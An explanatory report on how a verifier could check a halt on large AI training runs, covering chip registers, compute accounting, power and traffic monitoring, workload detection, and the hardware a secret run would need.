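# Verifying a halt on AI training: watching known sites and searching for hidden ones

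## What a training halt has to verify

A training halt is a binding stop to the training of AI models above an agreed size or capability. It may apply to one developer, such as a company whose latest model has crossed a danger threshold, or to every developer in every participating country. In both cases, a verifier has to check that the training has stopped. The verifier could be a regulator, another state or an international body.

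When a halt applies to one developer, the verifier starts with a list of the buildings where the company keeps or rents its computers, and mostly has to watch what happens in them. A worldwide halt requires the same monitoring at many more sites, along with evidence that nobody is training a large model at an unreported one. Verifiers need satellites, electricity records, customs data and informants mainly to gather that evidence.

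### Training runs, chips and units

Today's AI models consist of numbers called parameters or weights, and the largest models have hundreds of billions to trillions of them. Training sets these numbers. A program feeds the model examples, measures how far its output is from the desired one, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. A training run is one such process from start to finish. Developers usually begin with pre-training, where the model learns general patterns from an enormous body of text and other data, and then move on to post-training, which adapts the model to particular tasks or ways of behaving. When people later use the model, its parameters stay fixed. This use is called inference, and a halt on training can allow it to continue. Allowing inference makes a halt harder to verify, because the same chips can do both.

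AI chips are processors that do huge numbers of multiplications in parallel. Developers install them by the thousand in data centers, which are buildings with large power supplies and cooling systems. They wire the chips into clusters so that many can work on one model. One data center can house several clusters.

The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it uses, in FLOP (floating-point operations). Hardware has its own unit, the H100-equivalent, which is the computing power of one H100 chip from the American company Nvidia. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put this at 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, or very nearly 10^15. Time connects the two units:

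FLOP = H100-equivalents × 10^15 × share of rated speed achieved × seconds

A thousand H100-equivalents running at half their rated speed perform about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP in a month. Scher and colleagues put the training compute of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10^24 FLOP. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the figure for the most powerful models of 2024 at roughly 10^25 FLOP, though the frontier has moved since then.

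### The claims behind a halt

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the think tank RAND, break the verifier's task into claims that together leave no room for a large violation. By large they mean thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Their scheme starts from declarations: whoever owns or uses that much computing power reports, confidentially, what it has and what it does with it. The verifier then has to establish that:

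- Declared uses are compliant. The owner really ran the work it reported, and the rules permit that work.
- Known sites have no unreported uses. The declared work explains all the large-scale computing the chips there have done.
- No hidden sites or large scattered collections of chips exist. This includes an unreported cluster inside a data center that the verifier already knows, as well as one standing on its own somewhere.

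If all these claims are true, nobody has broken the rules on a large scale. In practice, the verifier can establish each claim only with some probability, and Baker and colleagues mention 90% confidence as a level that a verifier might accept.

A single-developer halt rests mostly on the first two claims, which the verifier can check at the company's own sites and at those of its cloud providers, the firms that rent it computing power. The search for hidden sites only has to establish whether this one company has chips somewhere else, and the verifier knows whose accounts, staff and suppliers to look at. Baker and colleagues would require both owners and users of large clusters to file declarations, so a rented cluster should be declared twice. A worldwide halt requires verifying everything on the list in full, and the search for hidden sites extends to every building in every participating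 country, with no particular company to start from. The verifier also has to account for states outside the agreement.

A halt is a claim that something did not happen, so verifying one requires accounting for all of a company's chips. Less is needed when a company only wants to prove how it trained one particular model, because it does not have to account for all its other chips. Verifying a halt is easier in one respect if the agreement sets its limit in FLOP, since the verifier then needs to know only how large a run was, not how capable the resulting model is. A limit on capability would require model testing, and Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, regard the science of that as still in its early stages.

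A cheat needs only one gap, so the arrangement is only as strong as its weakest check. Suppose the verifier would catch secret training at a declared site 90% of the time but would find a hidden site only 30% of the time. A rational cheat would build the hidden site, so the chance of detection would be about 30%, and adding inspectors at the declared sites would not raise it. Baker and colleagues add that a cheat could combine some unexplained time at declared sites with a modest number of hidden chips, each too small to count as a violation on its own. They propose a safety margin, for instance setting the threshold for each check at half the amount the agreement is meant to prevent.

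A halt by one developer is much easier to check, but it gains less time the closer its rivals are, which is the reason to want a halt that also covers its competitors. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped and nobody else did, they expected the next closest developer to catch up in a couple of years. These are rough guesses from a time when the field looked different.

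### Correct and complete

Baker and colleagues adapted their framework from one that the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, uses for civilian nuclear programmes. In that field, a declaration is correct if what it contains is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. If a country declares forty data centers and inspectors find the reported chip count accurate at every one, they have shown that the declaration is correct. They have not shown that it is complete, because the country could have a forty-first data center that it didn't declare. Iraq's declarations before 1991 were incomplete in this way, since they left out its secret nuclear work.

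Completeness is harder because it is a claim of absence. To prove that a hidden site exists, one good find is enough. To argue that none exists, the verifier has only a pile of searches that came up empty, and an empty search is worth as much as its chance of having found something. The arithmetic is short. Let *p* be the probability, before searching, that a hidden site exists, and let *d* be the probability that the search would find it if it did. After an empty search the probability falls to

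*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

If a verifier starts out thinking there is a 20% chance of a hidden site, and its search would find such a site 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers that estimate to about 2%. If the search works half the time, the estimate falls only to 11%. If it works a tenth of the time, the estimate stays above 18%, so the verifier has learned almost nothing.

The value of *d* depends heavily on a site's size. Scher and colleagues consider the largest data centers, those above 100,000 H100-equivalents, hard to hide because of their footprint and power draw, and they rate smaller clusters as easier to hide. A verifier will therefore never be able to rule out every hidden site. At most, it can give a low probability that a hidden site above a certain size exists. This assurance is useful if a site of that size is too small for a dangerous training run.

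Scher and colleagues expect each of the two leading powers to assume that the other is hiding chips, so they reject voluntary registration as insufficient. They also reject registering only newly made chips and waiting for the old ones to become a small share of the total. A secret training run needs a certain number of chips, regardless of how many others exist.

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings, for two reasons. Few companies can make AI chips, so a verifier could in principle learn how many left the factories and subtract those it has located to find how many are missing. Advances in training across separate sites also let many data centers act as one, so no single building has to stand out. The count of missing chips is only as accurate as the production and sales records behind it.

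### What each method needs from the other side

Wasil and colleagues list ten methods of detection and sort them by the cooperation they require. The first group is national technical means, which a state can use without the other side's permission. They use the term broadly to include satellite and aerial sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. The second group requires access for inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers, with interviews and document audits. The third group is built into hardware and consists of chips that report their location and chips that send an alert when someone uses them for a forbidden purpose.

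Verifying a halt by a single developer depends mostly on access, which a regulator with legal power over the company may well have. Even so, Wasil and colleagues think inspectors would probably need chips with activity logs before a visit to a data center could reveal a forbidden run. Access is much less useful against undeclared sites, because inspectors have to know about a building before they can visit it, and finding it usually takes a method from the first family.

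Researchers disagree somewhat about how well these methods can find hidden sites. Wasil and colleagues call national technical means a valuable starting point and find infrared imaging particularly promising for detecting concealed data centers. Baker and colleagues count satellite images and open-source information among the less robust supplements, and give more weight to whistleblower programs, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. But they are unsure how effective these would be, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

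Reporting chips could help with both correctness and completeness, but they are still mostly undeveloped. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that versions secure enough to resist a capable state were two to five years of development away, and they knew of no significant recent progress. They argue that until such chips exist, inspectors have to know where a chip is before they can verify what it is doing.

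Nobody in this literature expects one method to be enough. Wasil and colleagues compare a good combination of methods to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. If two independent methods each miss half of all hidden sites, together they miss a quarter. But independence is a strong assumption, because a site too small to be noticed by satellite is probably also too small to stand out in electricity data.

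### A draft treaty as an example

The treaty text by Scher and colleagues is useful because it sets specific compute limits. It aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until someone knows how to build it safely. It bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP may go ahead under monitoring once the developer has submitted its code and data for review and on-site inspectors from both the United States and China have approved the run in writing. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that already existed when the treaty took effect. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP, and the public can download many of them, so the treaty aims only to limit how much people improve them.

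The hardware rule covers any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. A cluster of that size would have cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few private individuals own one. Chips count as one cluster if they sit together, share a fast connection or work jointly on a task. Within 120 days, each country has to move all such clusters to declared sites and submit a register of their locations, types and quantities, with serial numbers where these exist. It has to update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Inspections check whether the register is correct. To find clusters missing from it, the treaty relies on supply-chain tracking, intelligence, power monitoring, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a site that another party suspects.

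The two sets of numbers are consistent for new models. Sixteen H100s at full rated speed need about a week for 10^22 FLOP and two years for 10^24, or four years at a more realistic half speed, so a single unregistered cluster is too slow to produce a forbidden new model in any reasonable time. They are less consistent for old models, because the same sixteen chips would reach the 10^23 limit on further training in ten weeks at full speed, or five months at half. The treaty forbids such use, but inspectors could not detect it from the register alone.

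Without further measures, these thresholds would soon allow more capable models as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the FLOP needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would match one that used 27 times as much three years earlier. The treaty therefore also restricts research on training methods, though compliance with that restriction is harder to verify than the location of a chip. Baker and colleagues doubt that limits on computing power can hold off a given capability indefinitely, and see verification more as a way to gain time to prepare defences.

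The treaty is a proposal that describes its numbers as guesses and acknowledges that the political will for it does not exist. As of early December 2026, no such halt is in force. Support for slowing down has grown within the industry. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development and says those tools are missing today. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace in September. Their proposals depend on collaboration and to some extent on regulation, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), which lists pushback from President Trump among the obstacles.

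Governments have agreed to less with each other. The September summit between Trump and the Chinese president Xi Jinping ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*). It did produce plans for a channel to handle AI incidents and for a dialogue in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). Before the November meeting, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). Neither the channel nor the planned exchange would limit how large a model anyone may train.

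## Checking that declared sites have stopped training

At a declared site, the verifier knows where the chips are and has the right to enter, so the work resembles an audit. Inspectors count the chips, measure how heavily they are used and ask the developer to explain what the chips were used for. If permitted work accounts for nearly all of the computing, too little is left for a large training run.

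### Counting chips and watching the doors

Inspectors begin by checking the register. They count the chips, note their types and compare serial numbers, then install cameras so that no chip can leave or arrive unnoticed. Scher and Thiergart think countries could start on this immediately, because it requires access to the building rather than new technology. Inspectors can also put tamper-evident seals on the server enclosures, and at later visits they need to examine only a random sample of the seals. Baker and colleagues also propose checking a data center's design during construction, as nuclear inspectors do with plants, to look for rooms that could hold an unregistered cluster.

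Electricity use can also reveal such a cluster. If the grid delivers noticeably more power than the registered chips and their cooling use, something else in the building is using the rest. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) suggests combining grid records with readings from meters inside declared sites for this purpose, but leaves the method to future work.

Registered chips can also join a training run elsewhere without leaving the building, if data reaches them by cable. The verifier therefore has to monitor the building's network connections as well as check whether chips are being moved out.

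### Recording traffic and power

Inspectors could monitor a data center's traffic with a network tap, which copies the data passing through a cable, but developers will not let a rival's inspectors read their model weights or their customers' conversations. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that carries all traffic between the data center and the outside world. The gateway sends the verifier only hashes of the data, and the developer keeps the data itself. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data. Any change to the data changes the code, but nobody can work back from the code to the data. Later, the verifier can pick any hash and require the developer to submit the matching data to a secure facility for checking. Optical splitters, which divide the light in a fiber without any electronics,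 let both sides check the signal, so neither has to trust a processor that the other supplied.

This gateway would make it hard to bring a secretly trained model out of the building, or to let outsiders use it, without leaving a record that matches no declared work, but it would not stop the training itself. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, but so far it is only a design. Taps between the chips would reveal more about what the chips are calculating, but they are further from being ready. Baker and colleagues point out that manufacturers would have to redesign the hardware that carries traffic between chips, some of which sits in the same package as the chips.

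Power sensors are easier to install. A meter clamped around a supply cable works with existing chips, and the developer cannot use software to falsify its readings, as it might with the chips' own activity counters. A single meter where power enters the site is cheap but imprecise. Baker and colleagues think the smallest error margins may require a sensor for every chip, while one for each rack of servers would be simpler but less exact.

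### Accounting for chip-hours

Compute accounting means checking that permitted work explains all the computing a site could have done. The usual unit is the chip-hour, which is one chip running for one hour. In one of the methods that Baker and colleagues describe, the verifier calculates:

explained chip-hours = declared operations ÷ (rated operations per hour × share of rated speed achieved)

Suppose a site has 10,000 H100-equivalents and the verifier checks a month of 720 hours. Meters show that chips were off for 200,000 chip-hours. The developer declares that the chips spent the remaining chip-hours answering customers' requests, which took 9.5 × 10^24 operations. To work out how many chip-hours those operations account for, the verifier has to estimate how fast the chips ran.

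| | If chips ran at 40% of rated speed | If chips ran at 44% of rated speed |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours available | 7.2 million | 7.2 million |
| Chips off | 0.2 million | 0.2 million |
| Explained by declared work | 6.6 million | 6.0 million |
| Unexplained | 0.4 million | 1.0 million |
| Training that would fit | 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP |

At 40%, the unexplained hours are too few for a run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. At 44%, they are enough for a run about half the size of DeepSeek-V3's. An error of four percentage points in one estimate can therefore change whether the site passes.

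The unexplained hours also add up. Even at 40%, two months of them come to more than 10^24 FLOP, so the verifier has to keep a running total for as long as the halt lasts. The same percentage error at a site with ten times as many chips would leave ten times as much computing unexplained.

The speed is hard to estimate because, according to Baker and colleagues, it ranges from below 1% to around 90% of the rated figure, depending on the work, the hardware and the programming. A cautious verifier assumes that the declared work ran efficiently, since this leaves more hours for the developer to explain. But an honest developer with slow software would then fail the test, so Baker and colleagues suggest giving such developers technical help to reach the assumed speed.

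Measuring energy instead of time doesn't solve this. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden work would remain possible even with a perfect power meter. In their measurements of the A100, an older Nvidia chip, the most energy-intensive operations used about 25 times as much energy as the least intensive, mainly because of differences in number format. The same energy reading can therefore fit very different amounts of work.

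In the worst case, power readings alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's capacity in the declared number format. The figure can exceed one because the hidden work could use a less precise format, in which chips run faster. A real cheat might not reach this upper bound, but Kimpson and colleagues constructed a schedule that hid 0.41 times the capacity. The bound fell to 0.059 when they assumed, among other restrictions, that the verifier could re-run the declared work and observe the chips' operating conditions. If that margin held at the 10,000-chip site, it would still leave room for about 1.5 × 10^24 hidden operations a month. Power meters can support the other checks, but they cannot enforce a limit as low as the draft treaty's at a site this size.

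### Re-running samples

All of this assumes that the developer really did the work it declared. To test that, the verifier picks pieces of work at random, runs them again and compares the results. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, the chance that *k* random checks find at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Cankaya and colleagues give an example in which 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of exposing false reporting in 0.1% of records. The number of checks needed does not depend on the size of the site.

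A successful re-run proves that an answer came from the declared model, but the chips could have done other work that day, so the verifier still needs the chip-hour account. The verifier also has to check the declaration for duplicate or pointless work, which would make the account balance even if some chip-hours went to undeclared work.

Baker and colleagues propose running the calculations on small clusters where the verifier controls the machines and the developer controls what information leaves them. Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order". Checking is also difficult because the same program can give slightly different results each time it runs. Baker and colleagues think developers could remove this variation with little overhead for inference, but training is harder to reproduce exactly.

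### Telling training from permitted use

Re-running works well when the developer declares everything in detail. At a busy site with private data and a constantly changing load, the verifier also wants to determine, without reading the data, whether the chips are training a model or answering requests. This is the hardest part of the job because both activities consist largely of the same multiplications.

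During a large training run, the chips alternate between calculating together and exchanging results, which makes the site's power draw rise and fall about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this pattern in simulated readings from a single meter for the whole site. They detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute observations. Against the most effective disguise they tried, they detected at least 87% of runs over a day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small-scale training, that disguise raised the compute needed for the same result by 93% to 267%. But they had no measurements from a real data center, and other equipment with a regular cycle would set off the same alarm.

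Sensors on individual chips have worked well in the laboratory. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used recordings of one Nvidia H200 chip's current to tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reached 98% using chips' built-in counters, but detection fell to 43% for the disguised training that was hardest to detect.

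Both pairs of researchers taught their systems with examples of training, and such systems can fail on work that was not among the examples. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested two published versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier on new recordings. The first version gave the label "training" to every recording of a model processing its prompts. Processing prompts is ordinary inference, so a verifier using this version would accuse every honest site that runs inference. The second version made that mistake only 2.4% of the time, but it missed one form of hidden training completely.

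Kimpson instead proposes recording what permitted work looks like on a particular chip and flagging everything else. On one H200, this method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained forbidden training, disguised or not. It also detected all 188 scored episodes of training that alternated with inference, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, separate monitors on 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. An alarm also shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which might be a weather simulation or a mistake.

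The method depends on the reference recordings being what the site says they are, so inspectors have to witness them being made. When training made up about 5% of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed one kind of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would therefore have to test the monitor regularly with training they arranged themselves. Kimpson used a model of 168 million parameters on a single chip, and nobody knows yet how well the results carry over to a cluster of thousands.

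A verifier can also make training impractical by limiting the flow of data between groups of chips. During ordinary training, groups have to share corrections to the model's parameters. With 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, one full exchange is 200 gigabytes, whereas a written answer from the model takes up a few bytes per word. Scher and Thiergart, for example, propose groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. They consider this especially promising because it requires only physical access and minor changes to existing equipment, and can be done without seeing the developer's code. The limit would be less effective against training methods that rarely exchange data.

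Some critics object that limiting communication may slow reinforcement learning very little, since much of that training consists of a model attempting tasks, which is inference. Supporters reply that the limit should be combined with other checks. If declared inference accounts for nearly all the chip-hours, few are left for generating attempts. Re-runs would also help, because a model in training keeps changing and its outputs would not match those of the declared model. Inspectors could also require the developer to clear the chips' memory frequently and reload only the approved model. These replies are reasonable, but the checks they propose need smaller error margins than power readings have achieved so far.

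A much simpler option is to switch the chips off. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require owners to do this where inspectors cannot verify what the chips are doing, and inspectors would keep checking that they stay off. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) regard complete shutdown as a reliable last resort because the operator can cut the power to all the chips in a building from a single point. However, customers also lose the permitted services. Most of the methods above are meant to avoid this, but a verifier who needs a halt before they are ready may have to accept the loss at some sites.

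### Computers that one developer has not reported

In a single-developer halt, the verifier needs to look mainly at declared sites, but the company could also own or rent chips that it hasn't declared. At 2025 prices, 10,000 H100s would cost more than $300 million, and a purchase of that size shows up in a company's accounts. Baker and colleagues treat financial audits as a supplement because a company can forge documents, though forgery is riskier when employees can report it.

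When a developer rents chips, the cloud provider has records of the rental. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) examine what happens if a developer splits a training run among several cloud accounts or providers to keep each part below the reporting threshold. They assume that fewer than ten cloud providers can host frontier training. These providers already know who their customers are, how many chips each one rents and for how long. If they all reported large jobs to one regulator, the regulator could add up each customer's total. Seferis and Fist base their conclusion that detection is likely feasible on an analysis of scenarios rather than a trial, and providers share such information only partially today.

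A secret run also needs experienced engineers. The verifier can ask the company what each one it employs is working on, and interview them to see whether the answers agree.

Checking the developer's contracts, payments and staff narrows the search considerably, but only for computers that the developer pays for or operates. If a government or another company did the training for the developer, the evidence would be in that organization's records. The verifier would then need powers over that organization too, and the task would begin to resemble the search needed to verify a worldwide halt.

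### Evaluators already working inside companies

The nearest existing arrangements place outside evaluators inside AI companies. In October, Anthropic (2026) announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to that of employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work full-time inside banks. The company cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI (2026) announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

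Evaluators with this kind of access might notice a forbidden training run the way an employee would, for example through a conversation or an internal document. That is useful evidence, but it does not account for how the company's compute was used. To show that no run had taken place, they would also need an independent chip count, meters that the company does not control, and access to the cloud providers' buildings. Both arrangements depend on the company's consent, and neither covers developers that have not signed one.

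### What a perfect check on one developer would miss

Even if a verifier could account for every chip-hour at one company, it would know only that this company had stopped training. Its rivals could continue, and a competitor in the same country may be less far behind than the nearest Chinese company, which Scher and colleagues estimated to be six months behind.

The company's knowledge can also move when engineers resign and take years of experience to their next employer, and no meter at the old one would detect the loss. Baker and colleagues chose to account for computing partly because data and algorithms take up so little physical space that they are much harder to track than chips.

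Model weights are somewhat easier to protect. A network tap would record a transfer over the cables, a bandwidth limit would slow it, and guards can search at the door for portable drives, one of which could hold the 200 gigabytes in the earlier example. Anyone who obtained the weights could continue training elsewhere without paying for the first stage again. Scher and Thiergart list protecting weights against theft among the measures governments need to start early. But a company could also sell or publish its weights, so an order to stop training would have to restrict that separately.

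### Watching every declared site in the world

A worldwide halt covers the rivals too, which means repeating the whole procedure at every site they declare. Epoch AI's catalog *AI Data Centers*, updated in August 2026, covers 75 sites in North America, Europe and Asia. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the sites in the catalog held 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. If the other chips were in sites of the same average size, there would be around 500 sites altogether. The true number is probably much higher, because the catalog concentrates on large sites. At 1,000 chips per site, the remaining 17 million chips would fill 17,000 sites.

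False alarms increase with the number of sites. If each site is checked daily, with the 0.1% false-alarm rate from the simulated power readings, a single site would have a false alarm about once in three years, so a regulator watching one developer would rarely have to investigate one. With 500 sites, there would be a false alarm every two days, and with 17,000 there would be 17 a day. The inspectors investigating them would often come from a rival country, making their visits more sensitive than a national regulator's.

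The amount of unexplained computing also grows. If verifiers could not account for 5% of the world's frontier chips, the gap would be equivalent to about a million chips. These would belong to many owners, so no single company could use them all, but a government that directed several companies might combine its country's share.

Koopmanschap and Barten nevertheless expect that monitoring known sites will remain feasible even if dangerous training comes to need much less computing, because inspectors can monitor each chip wherever it is. Inspectors would have to cover more sites, which would cost more. They expect the search for undeclared sites to fail first, since a smaller facility is harder to tell from an ordinary building.

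## How much hardware a secret training run needs

How easily a verifier can find an undeclared site depends on how large the site has to be. To estimate that, one can solve the earlier formula for the number of chips:

chips = total FLOP ÷ (operations per second per chip × utilization × seconds)

Utilization is the share of a chip's rated speed that a training program achieves. Berg and Ho (2025) assume 40% in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* Among 22 models with usable data, Epoch AI found that utilization rose slowly, by a factor of about 1.1 a year.

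### Chips, power and money

One H100 working at 40% of its rated speed for 180 days performs about 6.2 × 10^21 operations. Dividing the total operations in a training run by that number gives the number of H100s needed to finish it in 180 days.

| Size of run (FLOP) | H100s for 180 days | Power | Price of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 160 | 0.2 MW | $5 million |
| 10^25 | 1,600 | 2 MW | $50 million |
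| 10^26 | 16,000 | 19 MW | $500 million |
| 10^27 | 160,000 | 190 MW | $5 billion |

The power column is based on an assumed average of 1.2 kilowatts per chip. Berg and Ho put an eight-chip H100 server at 10.2 kilowatts and add 10% for cooling and other overheads, or 1.4 kilowatts per chip. Servers seldom draw their full rated power, so 1.2 is a reasonable average. The largest run in the table would use about a thirtieth as much electricity as New York City.

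The prices are based on Scher and colleagues' figure for 2025 of $500,000 for 16 chips. Berg and Ho's estimate of computing power per dollar implies a price over 40% higher. Published training costs are usually much lower than either, because they count only part of the hardware's price. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) multiplies the chip-hours a run used by the depreciated cost of the hardware, then adds 23% for networking. If chips lose their value over four years, a 180-day run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $76 million by that method, before electricity. But someone training in secret on their own chips has to buy all of them, so the purchase a verifier might notice is closer to $500 million.

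A training run needs fewer chips if they are newer. Nvidia rates its B200 at about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, and an eight-chip server draws up to 14.3 kilowatts. On the same assumptions, 10^26 FLOP would take about 7,100 B200s and 12 megawatts. Training with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones roughly doubles the speed of either chip, but it may make the trained model worse.

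The number of chips needed also depends on utilization. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs 21,000 H100s at 30% utilization and 13,000 at 50%. Splitting the run between distant sites lowers utilization, so the run needs more chips.

These figures cover only the final run. Berg and Ho point out that developers first carry out smaller experiments, including "derisking runs" that test whether a large run is likely to work. A secret project would need more time to do these experiments on the same chips before the main training, or more chips to do them alongside it.

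### Where recent models fall on the scale

Companies usually keep their training compute secret, so most figures for leading models are outside estimates. Berg and Ho give 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and about 4 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 3. In Epoch AI's data, Grok 3 was the first model to pass 10^26 FLOP, in February 2025. If the trend at the time continued, around 30 models would pass that mark by the start of 2027.

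Anthropic's recent figures suggest that some of these estimates are too high. On December 4, its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released this year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, some with considerably less. They include models that advanced the frontier, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The figure includes post-training, as backslashN noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the discussion forum LessWrong.

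"Most" allows for some larger models. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5.0 might have taken 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that a bigger run Anthropic has put off until January 2027 might take 1.5 × 10^27. These guesses are based on indirect evidence such as prices and hardware, and the disclosure had just led Nesov to halve an earlier estimate of the hardware used for another series of Claude models.

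| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | H100s for 180 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 | 640 | 0.8 MW |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10^24 | 800 | 1 MW |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 3,400 | 4 MW |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | under 10^26 | under 16,000 | under 19 MW |
| Claude Fable 5.0 (a guess) | 3 × 10^26 | 48,000 | 58 MW |
| Grok 3 | 4 × 10^26 | 64,000 | 77 MW |

The figures for DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models anyone can download, come from Scher and colleagues. Grok 3 is far from the best model today, although it probably took more computing to train than most of this year's Claude models. If a verifier assumed that only a training run as large as Grok 3's could produce a leading model, they would look for sites several times too large.

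### Three meanings of "frontier"

The smallest site the verifier must be able to find also depends on what the halt is meant to prevent. "Frontier" can mean a fixed number of operations, the best model that existed when the halt began, or the capability that led governments to call for a halt.

Breaking the draft treaty's fixed limit of 10^24 FLOP takes about 160 H100s running for 180 days. Better algorithms do not change that number, but they make a model trained with that much compute more capable. The choice of limit matters because a halt at 10^26 FLOP would have allowed most of the Claude models released this year. McCandlish made a similar point about regulation. Anthropic called 10^26 FLOP a starting point when it supported SB 53, a California AI law, but since June it has proposed 10^25 as the threshold for large developers.

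If the aim is to keep anyone from matching the best existing model, a secret project would need much more hardware at first and less over time. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The model's training compute is not public. If it was near Nesov's guess for Fable 5.0, a secret project would need about 48,000 H100s to match the model with the same methods. Developers may also have better unreleased models, and a verifier would have to know about those to set the standard correctly.

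The capability that triggered the halt may have appeared in a much smaller model, or in one already public. In the same newsletter, Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. If governments had called a halt because of that ability, nobody would need a new training run to obtain it. The verifier would then have to keep people from improving on it, and there is no particular number of chips that such improvement requires.

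Capability is also hard to measure at a common point. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that laboratories set common limits based partly on pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Pre-training loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve science problems and write code by attempting tasks and receiving rewards. Two models with the same loss can therefore differ widely in what they can do.

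The next table compares the three meanings, assuming that better algorithms cut the computing needed by a factor of three each year and that the first model with the triggering capability was trained with 10^26 FLOP.

| What the halt has to prevent | H100s at the start | H100s after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Any run above 10^24 FLOP | 160 | 160 |
| A match for the best model (3 × 10^26 FLOP) | 48,000 | 5,400 |
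| The triggering capability (10^26 FLOP) | 16,000 | 1,800 |

### Better algorithms and chips

The factor of three is Epoch AI's central estimate, with a range from two to six. It covers only pre-training, so the full saving, including improvements in post-training, could be larger.

Chips improve more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that hardware gives 1.35 times as much computing per dollar each year, and Berg and Ho assume a 40% yearly gain in energy efficiency. Over two years, all three rates together would shrink a run of 10^26 FLOP as follows:

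| | At the start | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP for the same capability | 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| H100-equivalents for 180 days | 16,000 | 1,800 |
| Power | 19 MW | 1.1 MW |
| Price of the chips | $500 million | $31 million |

The estimate depends mostly on how quickly algorithms improve. The project would still need 4,000 H100-equivalents after two years if their efficiency doubles each year, but only 450 if it grows sixfold each year. Better chips matter less, and they help only if the project can obtain them. If it used chips bought before the halt, its power demand would fall to about 2 megawatts, rather than the 1.1 megawatts possible with better chips.

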